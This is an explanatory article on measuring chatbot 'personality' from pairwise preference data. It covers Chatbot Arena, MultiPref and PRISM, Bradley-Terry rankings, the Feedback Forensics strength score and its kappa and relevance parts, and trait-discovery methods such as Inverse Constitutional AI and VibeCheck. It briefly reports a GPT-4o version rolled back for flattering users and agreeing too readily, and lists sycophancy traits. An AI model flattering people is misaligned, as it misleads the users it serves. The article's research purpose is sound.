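# Measuring the personality of AI models from preference data

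## Pairwise preference data and what it records

People who build and test chatbots use "personality" to mean the manner of a model's responses, including how long they are, how polite or confident they sound, and how much bold text and how many emojis they contain. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) gives an example in which several language models explain what the acronym HTTP stands for. All of them answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 keeps its answer very short, while the models from Anthropic (Claude) and Mistral write livelier answers with more bold text and emojis. Claude's answer is the wordiest.

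A conventional benchmark gives the same mark to two correct answers that differ only in manner. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, a model's score is the share of its answers that match the answer key. Users do notice manner, and in 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT after complaints that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. No answer key exists for how polite or brief a response should be, so researchers who want to measure such traits often start from preference data, which are records of people choosing between responses.

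Findeis and his co-authors built an open-source toolkit, also called Feedback Forensics, that works on this kind of data. They define a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from other models' and that people do not commonly regard as a capability. This includes writing style but excludes coding skill. This colloquial sense of "personality" is much looser than a psychologist's.

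### Comparing two responses at a time

Each record of pairwise preference data contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a voter's preference between them. Usually the responses come from different models, and the voter does not know which ones.

A person who scores a single text has to compare it with an imagined scale, and two people rarely imagine the same one. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, point out that choosing between two texts avoids this problem, and that annotators agree more often when they choose than when they score. It is easier to say which of two answers is friendlier than to rate either one's friendliness out of 10.

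### Chatbot Arena, MultiPref and PRISM

The toolkit's makers analysed three collections of preference data, and these differ in ways that affect what anyone can read from them.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that LMSYS, a research group from several universities, opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, covering more than 50 models, with 77% of conversations in English. By spring 2025 the total had passed three million, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), and the site had become LMArena.

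Arena's prompts are varied. Chiang and his co-authors grouped them by topic and found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. The voters are probably less varied. Chiang's team expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models. Nobody can check this closely from the public vote log, which identifies a voter only by a code derived from a network address.

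The site has released its data in several batches. For their main analysis of Arena votes, Findeis and colleagues took 10,000 English conversations from a release of 100,000 that the site gathered between June and August 2024. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) reports that the vote is a tie in 38.4% of that release's comparisons. Some models also appear far more often than others, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 7% of the comparisons and Mistral Large in about 0.8%.

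MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues described in 2025, has only about 10,000 pairs, but each has five verdicts: two from human experts, two from human non-experts and one from GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. An analyst can therefore check whether different kinds of annotator favour different traits in the same responses, which Arena's single vote per conversation does not allow. The dataset's builders took prompts from earlier collections (Arena itself, the chat logs WildChat and ShareGPT, and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers) and generated new responses to them, so MultiPref annotators, unlike Arena voters, judge answers to questions other people asked.

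PRISM departs furthest from the basic pattern. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The study ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023 and produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Before chatting, each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant for two conversations on anything at all, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. The prompts therefore lean by design towards religion, politics and similar subjects.

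In PRISM, up to four models replied to a participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from the participant. An analyst who wants pairs has to derive them from these scores, and four scores yield as many as six pairs. After the first turn, only the top-rated model continued, offering two versions of each further reply, so the later turns contain no comparisons between models. Kirk and colleagues also told every model to stay within 50 words so that length would not drive the ratings. Responses therefore have much less room to differ in length than they do on Arena.

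Because of its survey, PRISM is the only one of the three collections that lets analysts compare what people say they want from an AI model with how they rate real responses. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two, and they suggest that the particular conversation, the model or the design of the task may explain some of the gap. Still, an analyst who wants to know which traits people reward in practice has reason to look at their ratings and not just ask them.

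### From votes to a ranking

Leaderboards turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a single number, written ξ<sub>i</sub> and called its coefficient, and it assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their coefficients:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

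If two models have equal coefficients, each has a 1/2 chance of winning a vote. As the gap between their coefficients grows, the chance that the model with the larger coefficient wins approaches 1. Only differences between coefficients affect these chances, so the analyst sets one model's coefficient to 0 and finds the values of the others that make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose that voters have compared three invented models, X, Y and Z, 60 times per pair, with no ties.

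| Pair | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second model | First model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Y against Z | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| X against Z | 48 | 12 | 80% |

With Z at zero, the best fit puts Y at 0.69 and X at 1.39, so the ranking is X, then Y, then Z. The formula then gives X a chance of 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.39</sup>), or 80%, of beating Z, which matches the table. The other two shares also match, though real votes never fit this exactly.

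Arena used to publish Elo scores, which are also used in chess. Elo ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of play. On the Elo scale, the gap between X and Z would be about 241 points. Chiang and his co-authors switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates from a fixed set of votes. In simulations by Haak and Schaer, Bradley-Terry recovered the true ranking more accurately than Elo in every setting they tried.

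X could have beaten Y by 40 to 20 for several reasons. X may have made fewer factual errors. The two may have been equally accurate, but X may have written longer answers with headings, which most voters liked and some did not. Or X may have won all 20 prompts that asked for code and split the other 40 evenly with Y. Each explanation produces the same counts, and therefore the same coefficients, because the calculation doesn't use the wording of the responses.

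Chiang and colleagues observed something close to the story about code. They compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, and used another AI model to pick the winners. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. An overall win rate averages such figures, so it depends on how many of the prompts come from each topic.

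A vote also doesn't show that the winning answer was correct. To check the quality of Arena's votes, the same team had graduate students act as experts and relabel a sample of battles, with access to a search engine and three to five minutes spent on each. The crowd agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to ordinary voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The votes are therefore reasonable evidence of which of two answers people prefer when they read them, but weaker evidence of which is correct.

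A choice between two responses also doesn't record how good either one was. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, restricted to models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that did pick a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues found that the changes they could measure in prompt difficulty and the site did not explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, and concluded that voters' standards had risen. This is mildly good news for measuring traits, because trait profiles rely on which response voters chose over the other, and that part of the vote held steady.

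### Judge models and trait labels

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often have a language model compare the responses instead. A model used this way is called a judge model (also called an AI annotator or LLM-as-a-judge). In the Arena check described above, GPT-4 judged the same battles and agreed with the crowd 75.6% of the time.

When a judge model picks the better response overall, it records the same kind of vote that people already cast, and its reasons are just as hard to recover. Asking it a narrower question is more useful. Haak and Schaer showed language models pairs of texts, asked which text in each pair contained more biased wording, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to place all the texts on a scale of bias. The formula works the same way whatever question the comparisons answer, so it can rank texts by bias as readily as it ranks chatbots by popularity.

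Findeis and colleagues apply the same idea to personality. For each pair of responses, their judge model assigns a label for each trait, such as which response is more confident. This trait label can be the first response, the second, both or neither. On the HTTP answers, the label for verbosity should be Claude's response rather than GPT-5.5's, while the label for factual correctness should be neither, since both are right. To save money, the toolkit can request labels for many traits in one call. It can also run the judge on the same pair several times with different prompts and take a majority vote, which reduces the effect of stray answers but does not by itself remove the judge's systematic errors.

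Once a pair has both a vote and a set of trait labels, an analyst can look for reasons behind the vote. If voters chose the more verbose response in most pairs, the votes mostly agree with the verbosity labels in that dataset. The toolkit scores this agreement between −1 and 1.

### Three questions, and the data that bear on each

Talk about a model's personality tends to run together three questions that need different evidence.

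**Which traits do voters favour?** Measuring this requires human votes and trait labels for the same pairs of responses. Findeis and colleagues call a trait encouraged if the votes and labels agree more often than they would by chance, and they note that this agreement is a correlation. For example, if longer answers tend to be more accurate, people who vote for accuracy will also appear to favour length. The result is specific to the voters, prompts and model responses in the dataset. It still matters in practice because developers train models on preference data, and models can pick up traits that voters rewarded unintentionally.

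Measuring which traits a model shows doesn't require votes. The analyst needs pairs in which one response comes from the model of interest and the other from a comparison model, plus trait labels for those pairs. Instead of a human verdict, the toolkit uses a marker that always selects the response from the model under study, and then checks which traits go along with that marker. The result is relative to the comparison model. GPT-5.5 is terse next to Claude on the HTTP prompt, but it might look talkative beside a model that replied with four words. A model can also strongly show a trait that voters dislike, or lack one that they reward.

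Preference data are only weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. People who call a friend generous or a colleague stubborn usually expect the behaviour to carry over. But the prompts in preference data are whatever visitors typed or a research team requested, and an average over them can hide a model that sounds confident about history and hedges about medicine. Findeis similarly notes that his toolkit does not involve asking a model about itself or translate what it observes into broader qualities such as agreeableness. To support a claim about dispositions, researchers need to change the situation deliberately and see whether the trait persists. They may also compare the model's answers to questions about itself with what it then does, and examine its choices when it cannot have both options.

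## How agreement between votes and trait labels becomes a trait score

Feedback Forensics scores a trait by comparing two sets of labels for the same pairs of responses. To find out whether Arena voters favour structured formatting, for example, the toolkit counts how often the response voters chose is also the one the judge model labelled more structured. It then discounts the matches expected by chance and shrinks the score of any trait on which the responses differ in only a few pairs.

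### The labels on each pair

The input is a table with one row per pair of responses. Two columns hold the responses, and a third records which one the voter preferred. The prompt and model names are optional, but the toolkit needs the names to study a particular model. A separate software package does the labelling. *Inverse Constitutional AI* documents this package on the code-sharing site GitHub, under rdnfn, the account that also publishes the toolkit. The package currently does not use ties among the votes.

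Each pair can carry three kinds of label. The human label is simply the vote, which the toolkit imports with the dataset.

A fixed rule fills in the target-model label from the model names, without a judge. If the target is GPT-5.3 and it faced Claude Opus 4.7, the label selects GPT-5.3's response, whether that response won or lost the vote. If GPT-5.3 wrote both responses or neither, the label stays empty and the toolkit skips the pair.

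Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, as the judge that assigns trait labels. The judge receives the two responses in random order and a list of rules, one per trait. For each rule, it answers A, B, "both" or "none". Under its instructions, "both" is only for yes-or-no traits that the two responses share, and "none" is only for traits that don't apply. The judge may not declare any other tie and must answer even if it is unsure. The vote does not appear in the instructions, so the judge cannot copy it. With the paper's standard list, every pair gets 40 trait labels.

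### One calculation for two questions

The table below shows eight invented pairs of responses. Model X wrote one response in each pair, and model Y or Z wrote the other. The last column shows the judge's label for the trait "has more structured formatting".

| Pair | Response A | Response B | Vote | Target label for X | More structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | A | A | A |
| 2 | Y | X | B | B | B |
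| 3 | X | Z | B | A | A |
| 4 | Z | X | B | B | B |
| 5 | X | Y | A | A | A |
| 6 | Y | X | A | B | neither |
| 7 | Z | X | B | B | A |
| 8 | X | Z | A | A | neither |

The analyst compares the vote column with the trait column to learn what voters favour, and excludes pairs 6 and 8 because their responses do not differ on the trait. In the other six pairs, voters chose the more structured response four times and the less structured one twice.

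The analyst learns about model X by comparing the target column with the same trait column. X wrote the more structured response in five of the six pairs, all except pair 7. X could have scored just as highly even if the voters had hated headings.

The trait column does not depend on the votes, so one round of labelling can serve many comparisons. Findeis and colleagues labelled a sample of MultiPref's pairs once, then compared those labels with both the experts' and the non-experts' votes. They report that all the new labels in their paper cost slightly under 150 US dollars. rdnfn released those labels in *Feedback Forensics Annotations*, so other researchers can recompute the scores without running a judge.

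### Relevance, kappa and strength

The first of the three quantities in the score is relevance, the share of pairs in which the trait label picks one response over the other:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

*n*<sub>valid</sub> is the number of labels that are either A or B. Labels of "both" or "none" count only towards the total, as do failed labels, such as an answer the software could not read. In the example, relevance is 6/8, or 0.75.

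Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*, is the share of pairs with matching labels, among pairs where both labels pick a side. The expected agreement, *p<sub>e</sub>*, is the share that would match by chance. The toolkit sets *p<sub>e</sub>* to 0.5, which simplifies the formula to κ = 2*p<sub>o</sub>* − 1. Voters matched the trait labels in 4 of the 6 usable pairs, so their kappa is 0.33. Model X matched them in 5 of 6, so its kappa is 0.67. A kappa of 0 means the two sets of labels match half the time, as they would if one annotator tossed a coin, and −1 means they never match.

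Strength, the toolkit's main score, multiplies the two:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

This gives 0.33 × 0.75 = 0.25 for the voters and 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50 for model X. The guide in the Feedback Forensics web app has an equivalent formula, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × relevance, where accuracy means the observed agreement. The code uses the name "agreement" for a different metric, which divides by all the votes, including ties.

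There is a simpler way to read the number. If every pair has a winner, the formulas reduce to

$$\text{strength} = \frac{n_{\text{agree}} - n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

so strength is the margin of matches over mismatches, as a share of all the pairs. For the voters in the example that is (4 − 2)/8, and for model X it is (5 − 1)/8. A strength of 1 would require the trait to separate every pair and the labels to match every time.

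A strength near 0 is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that voters had no overall preference about the trait or that the two responses rarely differed on it. On the Arena data, "is more polite" and "includes inappropriate language" both have strengths within about 0.01 of zero. "Is more polite" separates 42% of the pairs but has a kappa of only 0.01, so voters chose the politer response about as often as the less polite one. "Includes inappropriate language" has a kappa of 0.70, which indicates a clear preference, but it separates only about 1% of the pairs. Even a kappa near zero does not show that individual voters are indifferent, since half of them may like politeness as much as the other half dislike it.

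### Why chance agreement is set at 0.5

Statisticians usually estimate *p<sub>e</sub>* from the labels themselves. Suppose two annotators pay no attention to the texts, and each picks response A 90% of the time out of habit. They will both pick A in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick B in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will match in 82% of pairs without having judged anything. The standard estimate does this sum with the observed shares:

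$$p_e = \frac{n_{1,A}\, n_{2,A} + n_{1,B}\, n_{2,B}}{N^2}$$

where *n*<sub>1,A</sub> is the number of times the first annotator chose A, and so on, and *N* is the number of pairs. An agreement rate of 82% then earns a kappa of 0, as it should.

The correction makes sense when both annotators see the responses in the same order, but the toolkit's software shuffles each pair before the judge reads it. A judge that always picked the first response would therefore pick stored response A half the time and stored response B the other half. It would match the other annotator in half the pairs, whatever that annotator did, so 0.5 is the right figure for chance.

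In the comparisons between models, the standard estimate of chance agreement always equals the observed agreement, so kappa can't show how strongly the target model exhibits a trait. Findeis and colleagues stored these pairs in a fixed order, with the target model's response always in the same position, say A, so the target label is A in every row. If the judge finds the target's response more verbose in 70 of 100 pairs and the other model's in 30, the observed agreement is 0.7. The standard estimate of chance is (100 × 70 + 0 × 30)/100², which is also 0.7, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0. With 95 pairs instead of 70, both figures would be 0.95 and kappa would still be 0. If the target were more verbose in all 100 pairs, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined.

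Findeis and colleagues calculated kappa for ten models and 40 traits using the standard estimate of *p<sub>e</sub>*, and all 400 values were zero or undefined. A large difference between two models gave the same result as no difference. Setting *p<sub>e</sub>* to 0.5 instead gives the 70-pair example a kappa of 0.4.

The two methods hardly differ on the Arena and PRISM votes, whose pairs are stored in random order. The standard estimate of chance is within 0.013 of 0.5 for every trait, and the five most and five least encouraged traits are the same under both methods. The difference is intermediate on MultiPref, where 77% of the preference labels are for the second response and the estimate of chance ranges from 0.32 to 0.72 across traits. The standard method shrinks the strength of "is more concise" on MultiPref from −0.29 to −0.06.

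Findeis and colleagues treat that shrinkage as an error of the standard method, and their argument is sound for the judge's position bias. But shuffling the order of the responses for the judge does not remove the voters' position bias. If voters leaned towards the second response on their screens, and the second response was usually the longer one, their votes would match the verbosity labels even if they did not care about length. This would affect MultiPref only if its annotators read the responses in roughly the order the files store them. Shuffling the order for the voters as well would remove the problem.

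### Two Arena traits, worked backwards

The most encouraged trait in the Arena data is "has more structured formatting", with a strength of 0.17. To work out how often votes agreed with the trait labels, a reader also needs the trait's relevance, which is 0.71 because the trait separates the responses in 7,082 of 10,000 pairs. Dividing strength by relevance gives a kappa of 0.17/0.7082, or about 0.24. Reversing the simplified kappa formula gives an agreement rate of (1 + 0.24)/2, or 62%.

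When one response was more structured and the vote had a winner, Arena voters chose the more structured response about 62% of the time. This is a clear tendency, but someone who always predicted a win for the more structured response would be wrong in about 38% of these pairs.

"Is more offensive" applies in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. Its kappa is 0.74, so voters picked the more offensive response about 87% of the time, or in roughly 61 of the 70 pairs if every pair had a winner. Its strength is 0.74 × 0.007, or about 0.005. The table compares these two traits with two that Arena voters discouraged. The agreement rates are calculated from the kappas that Findeis and colleagues report.

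| Trait | Relevance | Kappa | Voters chose the response with more of the trait | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 62% | 0.17 |
| More offensive | 0.007 | 0.74 | 87% | 0.005 |
| More concise | 0.47 | −0.20 | 40% | −0.09 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | 12.5% | −0.05 |

Sorting by kappa would make "is more offensive" the most encouraged of the 40 traits on Arena, ahead of formatting, which differs in 100 times as many pairs. Sorting by agreement rate would give the same order, because kappa with chance agreement at 0.5 is a rescaled agreement rate. Findeis and colleagues recomputed their main results with these alternatives and report that their conclusions hold under each, once each metric's limits are taken into account. They prefer strength because most users will learn more about a dataset from a trait that appears in most of it.

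### Intervals and significance tests

A different 10,000 conversations from the same summer would have given slightly different scores. Findeis and colleagues estimate how different with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. The computer draws 10,000 pairs at random from the 10,000 in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the trait's strength in this new sample, then repeats the whole procedure many times (10,000 in the toolkit). A bootstrap 95% confidence interval is usually the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. For structured formatting on Arena, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.19.

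Intervals shrink slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The toolkit's comparisons between models use about 500 prompts each, and their intervals are several times wider. Claude Opus 4.7's strength for bold and italic text, measured against GPT-4o, is 0.34, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.41. A gap of 0.03 between two models on such a trait could easily be due to chance in which prompts the researchers used.

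The toolkit also runs a binomial test, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. Each pair in which each label selects one of the two responses is treated as a toss, and each match as heads. In 7,082 tosses, a fair coin lands heads about 3,541 times, rarely more than 100 above or below that. An agreement rate of 62% would be about 4,390 matches, far outside that range. The toolkit calls a positive score significant if chance would produce at least that many matches less than 5% of the time. For negative scores, it tests for too few matches.

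Even if none of 40 traits had any connection with the votes, testing them all at a 5% threshold would let through about two on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 traits, each has to pass at 0.125%. For a trait that applies in 20 pairs, this raises the number of matches needed from 15 to 18. Findeis and colleagues test four Claude models on 40 traits each, so they divide by 160.

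The toolkit uses the sign of the score to choose which direction to test, which roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm compared with the stated rate. This matters for borderline traits but makes no practical difference to a result like the one for formatting.

A trait can pass the test without being important, because the test uses only the agreement rate and not relevance. For example, "is more offensive" passes easily, since a fair coin would almost never land heads 61 times in 70. A strength as low as 0.005 can therefore be statistically significant.

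The interval and the test also treat the trait labels as fixed. The bootstrap redraws the pairs but keeps the judge's original label for each one, so a mislabelled pair stays mislabelled in every draw that includes it. Collecting more votes will narrow the interval but won't correct the labels.

The effect of the judge's mistakes on a score depends on the kind of mistake. If the judge picks the wrong response at random in a fraction *e* of the relevant pairs, regardless of how people voted, the measured kappa is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. With one label in ten wrong, a true kappa of 0.30 is measured as 0.24. Because random errors like these move scores towards zero, they can hide a preference but seldom create a false one.

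Systematic errors in a judge's labels can create or inflate a trait score. Suppose that a judge tends to label longer answers as more factually correct, and that voters like long answers for other reasons. The votes will then match the correctness labels too often, and voters will seem to favor accuracy more than they do. Findeis and colleagues found that their judge's labels for factual correctness tend to match its labels for verbosity and structured formatting. They note that the link is plausible, but that the judge's biases may also exaggerate it.

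An interval of this kind describes sampling error under one judge, so it can greatly understate the full uncertainty of the measurement. For GPT-5.1-Chat's use of casual language, again measured against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels give a strength of 0.03 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.06. Labels from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, give 0.63 for the same responses. This is the most extreme disagreement that Findeis and colleagues report among the GPT models, and most traits shift much less between judges.

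### What weighting by relevance hides

Weighting by relevance is a reasonable default for a summary. A summary of what people typically favor in Arena votes should list formatting before offensive language, which came up in 0.7% of pairs. The weighting also makes it harder for a trait to rank near the top by chance. A trait that applied in three pairs and matched the vote in all three would have a kappa of 1 but a tiny strength.

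The drawback is that a rare trait can never score highly, however strongly people feel about it. Strength cannot exceed relevance in absolute value, so "is more offensive" could have scored at most 0.007 on Arena. Voters rejected refusals about seven times in eight and concise answers about six times in ten, yet conciseness ranks as the more discouraged trait because it came up more often.

Differences between datasets can disappear in the same way. Where the label applied, Arena's voters mostly picked the more offensive response (a kappa of 0.74), while MultiPref's annotators mostly rejected it (−0.70). Only one other trait has a larger gap in kappa between the three datasets. But the strength scores are about 0.01 and −0.01, so the trait is near the bottom of the list when differences are sorted by strength. The kappas are based on only about 1% of the pairs in each dataset, and the prompts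 differ, so the contrast needs checking by hand. A developer who planned to train a model on Arena votes would want to make that check, but would see no reason to from a list sorted by strength.

Even for common traits, comparing strengths across datasets mixes up how consistently voters favour a trait with how often it separates the two responses in a pair. PRISM's participants favoured responses with more bold and italic text more consistently than Arena's voters did, with a kappa of 0.35 against 0.13. But such text separated only 2% of PRISM's pairs, compared with 60% of Arena's, so the strengths are 0.01 for PRISM and 0.08 for Arena. PRISM's strength is lower because its participants rarely had to choose between responses that differed in this trait, not because they cared less about it.

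Relevance also depends on how readily the judge applies a trait label. Although "is more verbose" and "is more concise" are near opposites, on Arena the judge picked a more verbose response in 96% of pairs but a more concise one in only 47%. Voters' preferences on the two traits were similarly firm, with kappas of 0.16 and −0.20. Verbosity looks like a much bigger influence than concision, with strengths of 0.16 and −0.09, entirely because of the judge's threshold for calling a response concise.

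The web app lets users choose which metric to display and sort by, so none of this information is lost. An analyst looking for rare problems can sort by kappa, set a minimum number of pairs to exclude flukes, and read the remaining pairs, which is feasible when there are only 70. But sorting cannot help if the prompts never bring the trait out. For their comparisons between models, Findeis and colleagues filtered the prompts by hand, partly to keep out offensive content, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then found no pair in which one response was more offensive than the other. Every model's strength on that trait is therefore 0.00, though the same models might differ considerably on prompts that provoke offensive responses.

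## Choosing which traits to test: fixed lists and automatic discovery

The strength formula works for any trait a judge model can label, but someone has to choose the traits first. If nobody asks the judge about sarcasm, the profile will have no score for it, however sarcastic the models are. An analyst can write the list in advance or use software to look for differences between responses. With a fixed list, the judge answers the same questions for every model and dataset, so the scores are comparable. Automatic discovery can find traits nobody had thought of, but it tends to produce a different list on each run.

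### The curated list of 40 traits

The standard trait list in Feedback Forensics has 40 entries in five categories. Each entry completes a sentence that begins "Generating a response that".

| Category | Traits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 8 | is more verbose; uses more emojis |
| Tone | 10 | is more polite; uses more casual language |
| Engagement and sycophancy | 10 | compliments the user's question; uses more humour |
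| Safety and harm | 6 | refuses to answer; suggests illegal activities |
| Reasoning and justification | 6 | makes more confident statements; provides more examples |

Findeis and colleagues gathered candidate traits from research on models' quirks and annotators' biases, from online discussions, and from earlier runs of two discovery tools, Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck. The sources they cite for individual traits vary in quality. For an enthusiastic tone, they cite Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes, for its page on GPT-4o "glazing" (flattering) its users. They kept traits that several sources mentioned, that did well in their own experiments, and that they thought could be informative, though some meet only two of these conditions.

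This procedure favours traits that people had already noticed and named, and traits that vary in the team's data, which were mostly English conversations with chatbots. However, nine of the 40 traits separate about 5% or fewer of the pairs in the Arena data, and six of those nine concern sycophancy or harm, so the team evidently kept some rare traits because they matter.

The 40 scores are not independent of one another. "More formal" and "more casual" are near opposites, as are verbosity and concision, and a friendly response will often be polite and empathetic too. A single change in a model could therefore shift several scores. Two entries, factual correctness and following the requested output format, look more like capabilities than personality as Findeis and colleagues define it. They describe the list as a default for users to extend, and the toolkit accepts a user's own traits or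 ones that software has proposed.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

The labelling package that rdnfn publishes implements Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), an algorithm by Findeis, Kaufmann and three co-authors. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. ICAI works backwards. It starts from judgements that people have already made and looks for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same ones:

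$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* stands for the original preferences and *p<sub>M</sub>*(*c*) for the preferences that model *M* gives when it follows constitution *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and *n* is the maximum number of principles. The algorithm approximates a solution in five steps:

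1. **Propose.** A language model reads one pair of responses and the preference between them, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for each pair.
2. **Cluster.** The software converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles whose embeddings are close together.
3. **Sample.** It keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group, which removes most duplicates.
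4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and answers that it favours the first response, favours the second, or isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The software discards principles that do not help to recover the original preferences and, by default, those relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

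The ranking in the last step is close to a ranking by strength. The 10% threshold is much harsher than weighting by relevance, because it removes rare traits altogether. On the toolkit's Arena sample, a principle about refusals would fail this filter, even though voters strongly dislike refusals.

To test a constitution, the researchers gave it to a language model and measured how well the model recovered preferences it had not seen. They first built small datasets from known rules, including one with preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The constitutions improved the agreement of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with these arbitrary preferences, and the principles often resembled the original rules.

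A harder test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four human annotators. GPT-4o already agreed with most of their verdicts, so adding a constitution made little difference. The team then reversed every preference. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels, and a constitution derived from 65 pairs raised this to 66% on 65 new pairs. With 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

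The principles therefore contain information about the preferences, since following them led a model to depart from its default answers. But reversing GPT-4o's default answers would have scored about 73% in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one, so the constitutions missed much of a simple pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions written by GPT-4o, so the result also depends on the model that reads them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* describes constitutions as lossy and non-unique summaries. Two different lists can reproduce the same votes equally well, so a successful list does not establish why people voted as they did.

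### VibeCheck

ICAI starts by looking for reasons behind a preference, while *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the differences between two particular models. The paper defines a "vibe" as an axis on which two texts can differ perceptibly, with a description of each end, such as formal at the low end and friendly at the high end.

In the discovery stage, GPT-4o reads prompts with both models' responses, five examples at a time from a sample of 20 in each round, and proposes axes. The system keeps the axes that come up most often. Two cheaper judge models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then score each pair of responses on each axis as 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is higher, and 0 if they are level or the axis does not apply. Each judge scores every pair in both orders, and its score becomes 0 if its answer depends on the order.

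VibeCheck uses these scores in three ways:

- **Judge agreement.** The system calculates Cohen's kappa between the two judges and drops any axis below 0.2.
- **Model identification.** A separability score, which is the average of the pair scores, measures how consistently an axis separates the models. The calculation is the same as for strength. The system drops axes below 0.05, then trains a simple classifier to guess from the remaining scores which model wrote which response.
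- **Preference prediction.** Another classifier uses the same scores to guess which response the voter chose. This is a measure of the whole set of axes, not a filter on each one.

In later rounds, GPT-4o examines the pairs where the first classifier misidentified which model wrote which response, and looks for differences the current axes miss. Dunlap and colleagues found that after three to five rounds, new axes reduced these errors only slightly.

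They tested the system on Arena votes between Llama-3-70b and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, and compared it with a fixed list of ten axes that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the data. Guessing would score about 50% on both prediction tasks.

| Axes | Identifies the model | Predicts the vote | Average kappa between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 69% | 60% | 0.42 |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80% | 61% | 0.46 |
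| Fixed list of ten | 72% | 61% | 0.51 |

After one round, discovery was slightly worse than the fixed list at both telling the models apart and predicting votes. After three rounds, it was clearly better at telling the models apart but no better at predicting votes. The extra differences it found helped identify the models, but such differences need not matter to voters. A longer search may therefore add little for an analyst who wants to know what people reward, but it is more worthwhile for one who wants to know how two models differ.

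Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5. VibeCheck recovered most of the people's ten observations, but it missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and that it sticks closely to the question while humans wander off topic. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the misses to the model that proposes the axes, since GPT models share these weaknesses. A discovery tool can systematically miss some traits, and running it longer will not necessarily reveal them.

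### Discovery with sparse autoencoders

Both systems rely on a language model to notice differences by reading examples. WIMHF, the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), looks for patterns in embeddings, then asks a language model to describe them.

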